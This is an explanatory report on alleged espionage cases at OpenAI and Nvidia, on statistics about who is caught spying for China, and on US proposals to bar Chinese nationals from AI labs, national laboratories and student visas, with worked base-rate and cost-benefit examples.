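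A foreign government may have had an agent inside OpenAI. Or it may have been trying to hire one of its own citizens back from a famous company, as many governments do, and looked after his family when he got into trouble. Neither account explains why anyone would hide a recorder. Timing undid the espionage charges against Ding, but it would be less of an obstacle here because Alfozan's alleged contacts with the royal began well before OpenAI found the device. Evidence that the contacts had anything to do with the device is missing.

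Alfozan pleaded not guilty in November. His lawyer, David Rizk, then asked for his release and told the court that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), prosecutors replied that Rizk was assuming, without support, that their investigation was over. On 24 November Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post. "The government doesn't have that."

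Tse was deciding whether Alfozan would flee, so his remark describes the evidence he had that day and does not clear Alfozan. Tse ordered Alfozan to wear an ankle monitor and stay in northern California. 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026) gives January 2027 as the date of the next proceedings. The day after the ruling, prosecutors asked the court to revoke Alfozan's release, arguing that his ties to Saudi officials still gave him a reason to flee. A judge was due to hear the request on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

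A ban on Chinese nationals would not have affected Alfozan's employment. Advocates of restriction could respond by widening the ban to citizens of every state that might pressure or recruit its people abroad. The list would then include Saudi Arabia and presumably Iran. In February 2026 a grand jury indicted three engineers from San Jose on charges of conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies, with some of the data allegedly going to Iran, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*). A longer list would address the complaint that the policy singles out China, but the labs would lose more researchers, and the ban still would not have applied to an American such as Xiaoqing Zheng.

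Other precautions are more relevant to what prosecutors describe. OpenAI found the recorder and says it used its own models to analyse the device and identify the employee who had planted it. A rule requiring staff with sensitive access to report job offers from foreign officials might also have revealed the alleged messages months earlier, although someone planning to spy would have good reason to break it.

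### Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected agent

The Nvidia case is the only one of the three with an alleged link to Chinese intelligence, and nobody has accused a researcher in it. In early November 2026 Jensen Huang admitted to a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud-computing company. US officials believe that China's Ministry of State Security recruited her and that surveillance showed her feeding information to Beijing, according to press reports summarised in Jason Ma's *Fortune* article *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (2026).

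Those claims became public through the press, and no criminal charge against her had been reported by mid-November. The Chinese government called the allegations "purely unsubstantiated and directed at smearing China", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Jensen Huang steps down as Nvidia CEO*. The newspaper added that she had reportedly returned to Beijing, which would make a trial unlikely even if prosecutors charged her.

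Nvidia's board opened an investigation but said it did not think national security or company secrets had been compromised. The Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) reports that Huang resigned on 12 November and that the finance chief, Colette Kress, took over as interim chief executive. His resignation is weak evidence of a leak, because a board can lose confidence in a chief executive over a relationship like this whether or not he disclosed any secrets. The board's statement is also weak evidence that nothing leaked, because the company had an obvious interest in believing that.

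The officials and the board could both be right. Someone close to Jensen Huang might have learned a good deal that would interest Beijing without seeing any chip designs. Ma notes that Huang kept his access to President Trump and senior officials while US intelligence agencies were raising alarms about the relationship. The administration's plans for export controls, for example, would be valuable to China but would not be Nvidia's trade secrets.

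Megaspeed said it took its duty to comply with US export controls "extremely seriously". It later said that Alice Huang had left in August 2025 and that it had begun an internal inquiry, according to ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026).

Screening Nvidia's Chinese-born employees would not have helped, because Alice Huang worked for another company and Jensen Huang is an American citizen born in Taiwan. If the officials' account is correct, the operation resembled Yanjun Xu's approach to the GE engineer more than what Ding did, because in both cases an outsider cultivated somebody with access. The GE engineer co-operated with the FBI once agents stepped in. Stopping a chief executive is harder because the people who might warn him all work for him. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative quoted by Ma, said that companies should teach executives to recognise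 manipulation and give colleagues a way to intervene when an executive will not listen.

Advocates of restriction can still argue from the case that if Chinese intelligence was willing to spend time on the head of Nvidia, it would hardly ignore a 28-year-old engineer at Anthropic with parents in Nanjing. That is a reasonable inference about what Beijing wants, but weaker evidence of whom it approaches. Martin and Heijmans (2026), in *Nvidia Scandal Raises New Concerns About Scale of Chinese Spying*, described alleged operations in other countries. German prosecutors say that a couple posing as interpreters and car-industry employees cultivated professors in AI and aerospace, and drew some of them to China to give paid lectures that were in fact for state arms companies. Taiwan says that Chinese operatives look for soldiers in debt, lend them money and then press them for secrets. In these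 accounts, the recruiters looked for people with access and a need for money or recognition, who can be of any origin.

### A 90% estimate and an anxious autumn

American officials treated Alfozan's arrest as a national security matter from the start. Attorney General Todd Blanche described the case as an alleged attempt "by a Saudi national to steal sensitive communications" and also referred to the theft of "super intelligence technology", although Alfozan was not charged with theft. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the case showed why the United States had to win the race to superintelligence. Tse's remark that the government had no spy story came six weeks later.

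Martin and Heijmans wrote that the Nvidia affair had thrust allegations of Chinese infiltration of Western technology companies into public view. They also cited long-standing warnings from security services, including a statement by Britain's MI5 that it ran seven times as many China-related investigations in 2022 as four years earlier. The labs were hiring counterintelligence staff before the scandal broke. Neither the case of the bug at OpenAI nor that of the suspected spy at Nvidia involved a Chinese researcher, and the OpenAI case involved a Saudi. But the two cases came within five weeks of each other and probably looked like one campaign to a casual reader.

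The Malayalam-language Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, was 90% sure there were Chinese spies at OpenAI and Anthropic. It also reported him as saying that China was capable of stealing from US AI companies and hacking them. The report appeared on 7 October, six days before prosecutors announced Alfozan's arrest and a month before Jensen Huang's admission. Coxon therefore cannot have based his estimate on either case, and the two cases do not confirm it.

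The figure appears to be a personal judgement. No prosecutor is publicly known to have accused an employee of either company of spying for China. A former researcher would have a good idea of how easily a colleague could copy something, but would not normally see the company security team's files, let alone the FBI's. Coxon may know of incidents he cannot discuss, but outsiders cannot assess those.

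Some indirect evidence supports his view. Ding uploaded documents from Google for almost a year before anyone noticed, and Xu's work shows that Chinese intelligence has tried to reach engineers at American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are more attractive targets than a maker of jet engines, and they have grown very fast. Beijing has probably tried to place or recruit someone at one or both, and such attempts sometimes succeed. An estimate of 90% may be too high, but it isn't absurd.

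Someone could also share Coxon's confidence that there are spies in the labs and still think it very unlikely that any particular Chinese employee is one. For illustration, if the two companies employ 1,000 Chinese nationals between them, only these employees could be Chinese spies, and each has the same independent chance, *p*, of being one, then the chance of at least one spy is 1 − (1 − *p*)^1000. This reaches 90% when *p* is about 0.23%, or 1 in 435. At that rate, two or three of the 1,000 would be spies on average.

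## How much nationality tells an employer about risk

No published study measures what share of Chinese nationals at AI labs leak secrets, or what share of their colleagues do. The best substitute is a count of people caught spying in the United States, across all industries and government. In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, a study for the Cato Institute, Nowrasteh (2021) identified 1,485 such people between 1990 and 2019, of whom 184 were born in China.

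### What the Cato Institute counted

Nowrasteh counted people convicted of espionage or a related crime, people awaiting trial, fugitives, and suspects who had killed themselves, provided they were in the United States at the time of the alleged offense. He left out hackers in China and engineers who had been sued by a company but not prosecuted. His definition of a related crime is very broad. More than half of the people he counted, 815, had broken the Arms Export Control Act, and 281 of those had supplied buyers in Mexico, probably mostly drug cartels. So he also gives figures without the arms cases, which are more useful to a company worried about its secrets.

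| Country of birth | All offenders | Annual chance of being one | Offenders without arms cases | Annual chance of being one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 583 | 1 in 13.1 million | 296 | 1 in 25.8 million |
| All other countries | 890 | 1 in 2.2 million | 374 | 1 in 5.3 million |
| China | 184 | 1 in 404,000 | 121 | 1 in 614,000 |
| Iran | 84 | 1 in 120,000 | 60 | 1 in 168,000 |

Excluding the arms cases, a person born in China was about 42 times as likely as a person born in the United States to become a known offender in a given year. Nowrasteh argues against restricting immigration, so he had no motive to exaggerate that gap.

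The comparison is still a poor guide for an employer. It inflates the gap because the American-born population includes children, pensioners and lorry drivers who will never see a trade secret, while many immigrants from China came to work or study in science and engineering. But Nowrasteh also added everyone who arrived on a temporary visa to the resident population, which shrinks the gap because a tourist who spent a week in Los Angeles counts as much as an engineer who worked there all year.

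An employer needs to compare people in similar jobs. Nowrasteh found that from 2010 people born in China made up about half of those accused of economic espionage, trade secret theft or conspiracy to steal trade secrets. If they held a tenth of the jobs with access to valuable secrets, they were accused at nine times the rate of everyone else. If they held a third of those jobs, the rate was only twice as high. Nobody knows their share across all industries, but among AI researchers at US institutions their share is probably a third or more.

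Nowrasteh also recorded people's country of birth, not their citizenship. His Chinese-born offenders include Dongfan Chung, a Boeing engineer who received a prison sentence of nearly 16 years in 2010. Chung was a naturalised American, so a ban on employing Chinese citizens would not have applied to him.

### Who spies for China

Nowrasteh counted 276 people who had spied for China or for someone there. Of these, 171 (62%) were born in China, 65 in the United States and 20 in Taiwan. Only five US-born Americans of Chinese descent appear anywhere in his database, slightly fewer than their share of the population would predict. These figures do not support treating a Chinese surname as a warning sign.

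The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists 224 reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. Where CSIS could identify the actor and the purpose, 49% of incidents directly involved Chinese military or government employees, 41% involved private Chinese citizens and 10% involved others, usually Americans recruited by Chinese officials. The Chinese share is much higher than Nowrasteh's, mainly because CSIS includes hacking. Hacking accounts for 46% of incidents, and American employers' hiring decisions can't stop hackers who work from China, such as army hackers in Shanghai.

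CSIS concludes that nationality, but not ethnicity, predicts espionage. It reasons that Chinese nationals are easier to coerce because they often plan to return to China or have close relatives there, whereas Americans of Chinese descent are very unlikely recruits. Nowrasteh's figures support the claim about ethnicity. The claim about nationality is plausible, but CSIS can't establish it from its list of cases, because it collected only Chinese ones and has no other group to compare them with. CSIS also describes the list as probably incomplete and "more anecdotal than we would like".

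Newer official figures count investigations. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) repeated a 2022 statement by Christopher Wray, then FBI director, that the bureau had over 2,000 investigations into Chinese government attempts to steal information and technology. Nowrasteh found an average of about 10 Chinese-born offenders a year from 2004 to 2019. Many investigations don't involve insiders, but the gap between the two figures is still consistent with very different estimates of how much spying goes undetected.

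Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues that insiders do the most damage and that changes in the FBI's priorities have weakened American defences. He relies on individual cases and gives no rates. He cites a 2019 report in *The New York Times* that 600 recruits of the Thousand Talents Program worked for US companies, and names two recruits who tried to steal secrets, Zheng at General Electric and Xiaorong You at Coca-Cola and Eastman Chemical. Joining such a programme is a much more specific warning sign than holding a Chinese passport, but even if 30 of the 600 had stolen secrets, 95% of them would not have.

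### Where investigators look, and whom they miss

Nowrasteh found 17 Chinese-born offenders from 1990 to 2003 and 167 from 2004 to 2019. Beijing may have recruited more people, there may have been more Chinese engineers to recruit, or investigators may have started looking harder. The number of Chinese defendants also rose after 2009, and in *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, Kim could not rule out a real rise in offending or a change in whom the Justice Department chose to pursue. Prosecutors failed more often against defendants with Asian names, which gives some reason to suspect a change in whom the department pursued.

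The government's choice of whom to prosecute also makes some nationalities look safer than they are. According to Nowrasteh, prosecutors rarely charged Israeli spies in the mid-1990s, although the government believed Israeli spying was significant. Officials may quietly deport a friendly country's agent or tell him to stop, so he never appears in the figures.

Spies who succeed are missing from every count. If investigators caught the same fraction of leakers in each group, the totals would be too low but the ratio between groups would be right. If the fractions differ, the ratio is wrong too:

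observed ratio = true ratio × (share of Chinese-origin leakers caught ÷ share of other leakers caught)

Suppose a company with 3,000 Chinese-origin employees and 7,000 others has caught eight leakers in the first group and two in the second. The observed leak rate is about nine times higher among the Chinese-origin staff. But if investigators catch 40% of Chinese-origin leakers and only 10% of the rest, each group had 20 leakers, and the true rate is about 2.3 times higher among the Chinese-origin staff.

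The real gap could also be wider than the recorded one, if Beijing's trained agents are mostly Chinese nationals and rarely get caught. Nowrasteh suspects that many of China's commercial spies are amateurs, who get caught because they make amateurish mistakes.

### An invented company with ten leakers

This example uses invented numbers and assumes for now that the company has perfect information. The company has 10,000 employees, 3,000 of them of Chinese origin. Ten employees will leak secrets, and eight of those ten are of Chinese origin. The leak rate is 8 in 3,000, or about 0.27%, in the Chinese-origin group and 2 in 7,000, or about 0.03%, among everyone else.

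A ratio of nine sounds like a strong reason to act. Yet if the company excluded all 3,000 people, it would lose 2,992 who would never have leaked anything, and it would still employ two leakers. Other assumptions give different results:

| Invented assumption | Ratio of leak rates | Innocent people excluded per leaker stopped | Leakers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 of Chinese origin, 8 of 10 leakers | 9.3 | 374 | 2 |
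| 3,000 of Chinese origin, 5 of 10 leakers | 2.3 | 599 | 5 |
| 3,000 of Chinese origin, 3 of 10 leakers | 1 | 999 | 7 |
| 1,000 of Chinese origin, 8 of 10 leakers | 36 | 124 | 2 |
| 3,000 of Chinese origin, 80 of 100 leakers | 9.3 | 37 | 20 |

The number of innocent people excluded for each leaker depends on how common leaking is within the excluded group, which the ratio does not measure. With a ratio of 36, the company still excludes 124 innocent people for each leaker. The number falls below 40 only if leaking is ten times as common as in the first row. Even if all ten leakers were of Chinese origin, 99.7% of the group would be innocent.

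A ban on only Chinese citizens would exclude fewer innocent people but also stop fewer leakers. If half of the 3,000 had become US citizens and the eight leakers were split evenly between the two groups, the ban would stop four leakers, miss six and exclude 1,496 innocent people.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) contains a similar calculation, with the same 10,000 employees and ten spies. The council assumed a lie detector more accurate than the evidence justified and found that, when set to catch eight spies, it would also fail 1,598 loyal employees. In the invented company, screening by nationality also catches eight spies but wrongly flags almost twice as many people. The council judged the polygraph too inaccurate for screening staff at the Energy Department's laboratories, and advised that if agencies used it at all, a failed test should lead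 only to further investigation.

An employer could use nationality to decide whom to check more often, without excluding anyone. William Press, a scientist who modelled airport screening, found that checking people in proportion to their risk works no better than choosing them at random, because screeners waste effort on repeated checks of the same innocent people (abstract quoted in Schneier 2010, *More Research on the Effectiveness of Terrorist Profiling*). The best rule is to check people in proportion to the square root of their risk, so a traveller nine times as likely as average to be a terrorist should get three times as many checks (Scientific American, *Face Value*). But this works only if the risks are accurately known, and it matters only if checks are scarce, which may not be true of a lab that can log the file transfers of all its employees.

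### How costly would a leak have to be?

Advocates of restriction have a good reply to the base-rate argument. Airports search every passenger, although hardly any carry a bomb, because a bomb on an aircraft would do far more harm than the delay from searching. If one stolen training method could end the United States' lead in AI, it may be worth turning away 374 honest engineers to stop one thief.

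That is a claim about expected losses. For each person excluded, a ban is worth having if

(*p* − *q*) × *s* × *L* > *V* + *K*

where all the terms cover the same period:

- *p* is the chance that the excluded researcher would have leaked, and *q* is the chance that the replacement will
- *s* is the share of the prevented leaks that would not have reached China by another route
- *L* is the loss from one leak
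- *V* is the value of the research lost because the lab hired its second choice
- *K* is the harm done if the excluded researcher works for a Chinese competitor instead

In the invented company, *p* − *q* is 1 in 420. If *V* and *K* add up to $1 million and none of the secrets protected by the ban reach China another way, the ban pays when a leak costs more than $420 million. If half of those secrets would have reached China anyway, for example through hackers, the threshold doubles to $840 million.

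Estimates of *L* differ widely. Nowrasteh used $250 million for each commercial spy, the highest award he could find in an American trade secret case, where the average was below $5 million. At that figure, the ban fails a cost-benefit test. *Insider Threats and Commercial Espionage* (2021), from INSA, an association of intelligence professionals and contractors, puts the annual cost of intellectual property theft at 1% to 3% of US economic output, or about $210 billion to $630 billion at the time. Nowrasteh calls such estimates unsound because they borrow from guesses about other illegal markets, such as drugs and tax evasion. His objection is fair, but a court award is also a poor measure because it compensates a company, and most of the feared harm from an AI leak would fall on the country.

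Research on Cold War espionage suggests that averages may mislead. Nowrasteh cites the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson, who matched East German intelligence records to the West German industries the spies targeted. They estimated that without industrial espionage, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. A relatively small number of high-quality secrets produced most of the gain, which supports the view that a single leak can matter a great deal. The gains eventually fell to almost nothing because East German factories could not use what the spies sent, but Chinese AI labs would have much less trouble using stolen secrets.

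Nowrasteh's own cost-benefit test covers a far broader policy, which would end all Chinese immigration and travel and revoke existing student and work visas. He calculated that this would cost $48.8 billion in the first year. To break even, it would have to stop 195 commercial spies a year, and the government identified seven in 2019. That is a strong argument against a general travel ban, but $21.2 billion of the cost is lost tourism, which a hiring rule at OpenAI would not affect. Counting only skilled workers and recent graduates on Chinese passports lowers the cost to about $10.2 billion and the break-even number to 41 spies. If one AI leak cost $10 billion, stopping two leaks would be enough.

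Whether the formula supports a ban therefore depends on numbers that nobody has. No one has measured *p* or *q* at an AI lab. The value of *s* depends on how Beijing would respond to a ban, and Nowrasteh expects it to hack more and to recruit more people born outside China. Such people already made up 38% of those he found spying for China. Evidence about *V* and *K* is indirect.

Advocates of a ban also have to compare it with cheaper precautions. If better monitoring stopped 80% of leaks by all employees, *p* − *q* would fall to 1 in 2,100, and adding a ban would pay only if a leak cost more than $2.1 billion. Monitoring might also catch the two leakers whom the ban misses. Such people exist. In a study for the Defense Department, Herbig examined 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offences since 1947.

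### What thieves do before they leave

A good warning sign is common among leakers and rare among everyone else. In the invented company, 80% of leakers are of Chinese origin, but so are 30% of innocent staff. Suppose six of the ten leakers and 50 innocent employees had copied large batches of files to personal accounts. A check for that would flag 56 people, and about one in nine would be a leaker. Flagging everyone of Chinese origin would pick out 3,000 people, and only one in 375 would be a leaker.

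*Spotlight On* (Collins, Spooner and colleagues, 2013), a study by the CERT insider-threat centre at Carnegie Mellon University, searched more than 700 insider cases and found 29 in which someone used a computer system to steal intellectual property from a US organisation for a foreign beneficiary. In 22 of the 29, the beneficiary was in the thief's country of birth. More than 70% of the thieves were scientists or engineers, compared with 21% of those who stole for American beneficiaries. Thefts for foreign beneficiaries also cost the victim four times as much on average.

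Collins and colleagues provide probably the best evidence that origin matters to an employer. They suggest that loyalty to a country of birth can override loyalty to a company. But they started with thefts for foreign organisations, so most of the thieves would be expected to have foreign ties. Their result doesn't show what share of foreign-born engineers steal. It also leaves out thefts for domestic rivals, and in Kim's data 42% of trade secret defendants had allegedly stolen for Americans.

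An employer can learn more from how the thieves behaved than from their nationality. In 26 of the 29 cases they planned the theft, and in 27 they tried to conceal it, for instance by deleting files or lying in exit interviews. In at least 14, they accessed information they should not have been able to see in their jobs. One senior engineer secretly consulted for a company in his country of birth, which paid him more than $150,000 over at least five years for his employer's secrets. Collins and colleagues recommend that staff report outside consulting and job offers from competitors, and that companies limit each employee's access to what the job requires. They expect these measures to work whether or not a foreign country is involved.

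Undeclared outside work would have been a good reason to investigate Ding, who became chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up while Google employed him. But such work can stay hidden for years. In the consultant's case, the employer found out only when it interviewed a former worker from the other company.

Money is harder to use as a sign. An FBI brochure on insider threats lists unexplained affluence, along with disgruntlement, unreported foreign travel and working odd hours. Debt can make a person easier to recruit, as in the Taiwanese cases, but many honest people have debts, and an AI company employee's sudden wealth may just come from selling shares. Odd hours look like an even weaker sign. Of the 20 CERT cases in which the time of the theft was known, 14 took place entirely during working hours and only one entirely outside them.

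Unusual downloads are probably the most practical sign, though Collins and colleagues studied only thieves and so could not say how often honest employees do the same. They found that most insiders stole within 30 days before or after leaving, and advised companies to keep access logs for at least a month and review them when someone resigns. A month of logs would have missed Ding's main uploads, which he finished about eight months before he resigned.

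## Proposals to bar Chinese citizens from laboratories and universities

Some members of Congress do not think better monitoring is enough. On 13 January 2026, eleven Republican senators asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to bar Chinese nationals from all 17 national laboratories. These government research centres, which include Los Alamos and Berkeley, do work that ranges from nuclear warheads to batteries, and they own some of the country's fastest supercomputers. President Trump had made them central to the Genesis Mission, his programme to speed up science with AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed in December 2025 to take part, so a ban could affect which of their employees can work on joint projects.

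### The senators' case

*Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026), a letter published by the Office of Senator Tom Cotton, states that about 3,200 Chinese nationals received approval in fiscal 2024 for access to the laboratories' sites, information or technology. That figure excludes permanent residents, and the senators thought there were probably hundreds or even thousands more Chinese citizens with green cards working there.

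The senators argued that background checks could not solve the problem. They said that the Energy Department's counterintelligence office cannot keep up with the number of applicants, that China hides people's ties to the Communist Party, and that Beijing can force even scientists without such ties to hand over what they have learned.

The argument about coercion is the hardest to answer. A background check covers a person's past. An honest physicist from Chengdu may have nothing to hide, and no check could predict that officials would visit her parents two years after she started work. A leak could also do far more harm at a laboratory that does military research than at an ordinary company, and many visiting scientists are easier to replace than an AI lab's best researcher. In the expected-loss formula, *L* may therefore be high and *V* low, which is when a ban makes the most sense.

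The laboratories have lost secrets before. The Washington Times (2026) reports that, according to the CIA, Chinese spying in the 1990s obtained secrets on every nuclear warhead the United States had deployed. A speaker quoted in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-45* said in 2025 that former Energy Department researchers were helping China develop hypersonic missiles and advanced submarines. If so, some of the damage came through the researchers' tacit knowledge.

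The senators weakened their case by overstating it. They wrote that Chinese nationals at the laboratories "will turn everything they know over to the CCP", but gave no evidence that even a small share had done so. They also wrote that China had become America's main AI competitor only by stealing and co-opting technology, which seems to conflict with Toner's testimony that Chinese AI scientists are innovative. An overstretched vetting office may be a reason for a ban, but it is also a reason to hire more staff or approve fewer people.

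The proposed ban would also stop applying to people once they became American citizens, even though they could still be coerced through their relatives. The best-known suspect in the 1990s investigations, Wen Ho Lee of Los Alamos, was a naturalised American born in Taiwan. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts and kept him in solitary confinement for nine months. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defence information, and the judge apologised to him for his treatment.

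Cotton and Mike Lee, the chairman of the Senate energy committee, wrote to Wright again on 23 June (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026). They cited the department's figures for Chinese nationals in fiscal 2025: about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 employees. The visits and assignments add up to 3,200, the same as the previous year's total. The January figure may therefore have left out employees, or most of the employees may have green cards. The senators also asked how the department allowed for the National Intelligence Law, which they read as binding every Chinese citizen everywhere, the broadest of the disputed readings.

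### Who can enter the laboratories now

Since 15 April 2025, 10 U.S.C. § 6222 has barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from non-public areas that directly support the U.S. nuclear weapons agency's work. The ban covers the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia), weapons factories and certain naval propulsion sites. Green-card holders are exempt.

The energy secretary can waive the ban for an individual, but must certify to Congress at least 30 days beforehand that:

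- admitting the person serves US national security
- the person will see no classified or restricted data
- the department has consulted other agencies about the risks
- a background review has found no undisclosed ties to a covered country's military or intelligence services

Los Alamos National Laboratory carried out the ban by cancelling site and computer access for people it had already approved. The lab said in its notice *Communication to the LANSCE User Community* that teams applying to use its particle accelerator could still include Chinese citizens, as long as those members neither came to the site nor logged in.

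Congress had considered a much wider ban in 2024. *US Lawmakers Aim to Limit Citizens of China and Russia* (Ambrose, 2024) reports that the Senate Intelligence Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would have barred Chinese citizens without green cards from all the department's laboratories unless they had a waiver. The final defence law limited the ban to the weapons sites and added a new screening process for the other laboratories, according to *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose, 2024).

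The Energy Department does not appear to have published a reply to either of the senators' letters. On 31 March 2026, 11 weeks after the first letter, it issued an order, *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), with new access rules that tightened screening but did not impose a general ban. The order cites the earlier defence law as its basis, and some of the tightening had begun before the senators wrote. In December 2025, Young's *Updated DOE Requirements for Jefferson Lab Access by Certain Foreign National* described new background checks and limits on who could host visitors for users of a physics laboratory in Virginia.

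Under the March order, a Chinese national who wants access to technology on a restricted list needs the agreement of the local department office, a written explanation of how the access benefits the United States, and counterintelligence vetting. An under secretary or a delegate then makes the final decision. Outside scientists who use shared research equipment at non-weapons laboratories are exempt from this extra review but still go through the ordinary checks. Approvals for Chinese nationals last at most two years.

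Guidance from Berkeley Lab (2026) allows the laboratory to make a job applicant a conditional offer, but the new employee cannot start until the checks are complete, which usually takes almost 60 days. The same wait applies to people born in a listed country who have since taken another nationality. An engineer born in Beijing who holds a Canadian passport would still have to wait, despite counting as Canadian under the export rules. Green-card holders would also have to wait, but naturalised Americans would not.

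Cotton and other supporters of a wider ban want Congress to pass the GATE Act, or *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2025), which was introduced in the Senate in March 2025. A House version followed in August 2026. The bill would bar citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from all 17 national laboratories and cancel existing approvals, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026). The energy secretary could make an exception if the benefit of admitting someone outweighed the risk, but would have to tell Congress within 30 days.

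The bill therefore allows an exception for a particularly valuable scientist, which the senators' letter did not mention. But it would reverse the burden of proof, and the department could hardly write thousands of individual waivers a year. The Free Beacon expected the bill to have broad support from both parties. In June, however, *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026), from Senator Mike Lee's office, said that Democrats on the energy committee were blocking the bill.

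### Student visas since 2020

The main visa rule aimed at Chinese researchers is a proclamation President Trump issued in May 2020. It bars Chinese graduate students and visiting researchers with past or present links to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, under which the military uses civilian technology. The ban does not apply to undergraduates or green-card holders. CSET researchers estimated in 2021 that it could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year. President Biden left the proclamation in place, and it has no expiry date.

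Marco Rubio, by then secretary of state, announced a much broader policy on 28 May 2025, saying the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or studying in critical fields. He did not define either category, so a student whose father had joined the party to get promoted at a state hospital could not tell whether she counted as having party connections.

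Trump softened the policy two weeks later, saying Chinese students were welcome as part of a trade agreement with Beijing, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000. He has since faced criticism from his own side. After he accused China in July 2026 of meddling in American elections, a Fox News opinion piece, reposted by ChinaTechNews as *If China targeted our elections, why reward it with 600,000 student visas?* (2026), urged him to withdraw the welcome.

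US student visas for Chinese nationals fell anyway, to 40,034 from 61,075 in 2024, according to figures quoted in *Student Visas From China and India Cut in Half Under Trump* (LaChance, 2026). Visas for Indian students also fell steeply, so measures aimed at China are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security limited student visas to four years (Chen 2026, *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules*). The administration said the changes would combat fraud and strengthen national security, while legal experts condemned them (Quaggin 2026, *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students*). The limit applies to every nationality, but it matters for AI because a doctorate in computer science often takes five years or more, so a student would have to ask for more time just as her research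 was becoming useful.

Some Republicans want to go further and end all student visas for Chinese citizens. Representative Riley Moore introduced the Stop CCP VISAS Act in March 2025, which would do this regardless of a student's field or level of study. Congress has not enacted it.

### The $100,000 work-visa fee

AI companies hire many foreign researchers on the H-1B, a visa for skilled workers. In September 2025 Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for certain new H-1B applications. Judge Leo Sorokin struck down the fee in a case brought by 20 states, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). An appeals court then refused to revive it, as Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026) reported in July.

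In September 2026 Trump extended the H-1B fee order for another year, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026), but Anderson (2026), in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, noted that the courts were still blocking the fee. The Department of Homeland Security has also proposed a fee of $103,265 through the ordinary rule-making process, which the original order had skipped. Public comments are due by 24 September, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026).

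The $100,000 work visa fee does little for security. It applies equally to engineers from Shanghai and Toronto, and a suspected spy would be no less of a risk because his employer had paid it. Under guidance from October 2025, employers did not have to pay the fee for students already in the country who switched to a work visa. It would therefore have mattered most for people hired directly from abroad, and more to a start-up than to a lab that pays its best researchers millions.

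| Measure | Who it affects | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban at nuclear weapons sites | Citizens of China and three other countries, except green-card holders | In force |
| GATE Act | Citizens of China and four other countries, at all 17 laboratories | Before Congress |
| 2020 proclamation | Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to certain institutions | In force |
| 2025 visa revocations | Chinese students with party ties or in critical fields | Announced, then largely contradicted by Trump |
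| Stop CCP VISAS Act | All Chinese students | Not enacted |
| Four-year visa limit | Students of every nationality | Announced in July 2026 |
| $100,000 H-1B fee | Certain skilled workers of every nationality | Blocked in court as of September, with a replacement proposed |

### A passport or an institution

The 2020 proclamation applies only to Chinese citizens with links to particular institutions. The clearest targets are seven universities known as the "Seven Sons of National Defence", including Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology. They answer to the ministry that oversees China's defence industry and train many of the industry's engineers.

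The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's academic research, plans to restrict collaboration based solely on the institutions involved. Hsiao (2026), in *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027*, reports that from fiscal 2027 the foundation will forbid the scientists it funds to collaborate with organisations on the government's restricted lists. Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, reports that the ban extends to those organisations' employees and replaces case-by-case approval. The ban would exclude an American employed by a listed university in Harbin from a funded project but not a Chinese citizen employed by Stanford.

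Some opponents of citizenship bans accept rules of this kind. The Biden administration ended the China Initiative and objected to banning Chinese citizens even from the weapons laboratories, yet it kept the 2020 proclamation. These positions are consistent, because a link to a missile laboratory is better evidence about a person's work than a citizenship shared with 1.4 billion people. A narrower test also excludes fewer innocent people for each leaker it stops, if leakers are more common among people with military links.

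But an institution test is easier to cheat, because leaving a military laboratory off a CV is easier than faking a passport. The senators' warning about concealed affiliations is most persuasive on this point. The test can also be unfair to honest applicants. The 2020 proclamation covers past study, so a researcher who went to Beihang at 18 because of her exam results may still be ineligible for a visa ten years later. The government has never published a full list of the institutions the proclamation covers.

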